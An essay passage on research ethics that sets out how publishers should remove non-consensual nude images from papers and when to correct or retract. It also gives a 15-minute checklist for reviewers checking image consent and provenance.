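Cintaqia and colleagues have called on research repositories to take down the nude images in published papers. Publishers have three remedies, which they should not treat as interchangeable.

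The publisher should remove the image first. It can do this immediately, much as USENIX acts on a copyright notice, without waiting months for an investigation of the authors.

A correction is appropriate when a paper's results still stand but its description of the data is incomplete, for example because it omits that nobody consented. If the authors lied about consent, or the results depend entirely on images they should not have used, retraction is more appropriate. Neither should replace removing the images.

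A dated note saying what the publisher removed from a figure and why would preserve the scientific record well enough, though some editors will object that changing a figure tampers with that record. The publisher could also keep a restricted copy of a lawful image in case of a dispute. Illegal images of children need a different procedure, directed by the authorities. Each paper would take little work, apart from tracking down copies on other sites.

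Cranor and colleagues recommend that every conference adopt a procedure for reporting and investigating violations, or say whose procedure applies, and explain how retractions work in practice. They also want conferences to publish the number of ethics reviews and their broad outcomes, and want professional societies to require this of the conferences they sponsor. The chairs already have these numbers, so publishing them takes little work. It also avoids most confidentiality problems, because the counts don't reveal anything about individual papers.

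### Fifteen minutes with a paper

A reviewer doesn't have to wait for any of these reforms. If a paper uses images of real people, she can make these checks in about 15 minutes:

1. Look through every figure and the supplementary material for identifiable or intimate photographs (two minutes). If a picture may show a child in a sexual way, stop, tell the chairs, and do not copy or forward it.
2. Find the sentence that says where the images came from, and search online for the dataset's name with "withdrawn" or "taken down" (four minutes).
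3. Search the paper for "consent", "IRB" and "exempt". Check whether the people shown agreed, and what the board actually approved (three minutes).
4. Check who labelled the images, who can open them, when the authors will delete them, and whether they plan to release them (three minutes).
5. Write down the problem, the page, the rule and the change you want. Put this in the review, and flag the paper or tell the chairs if the problem is serious (three minutes).
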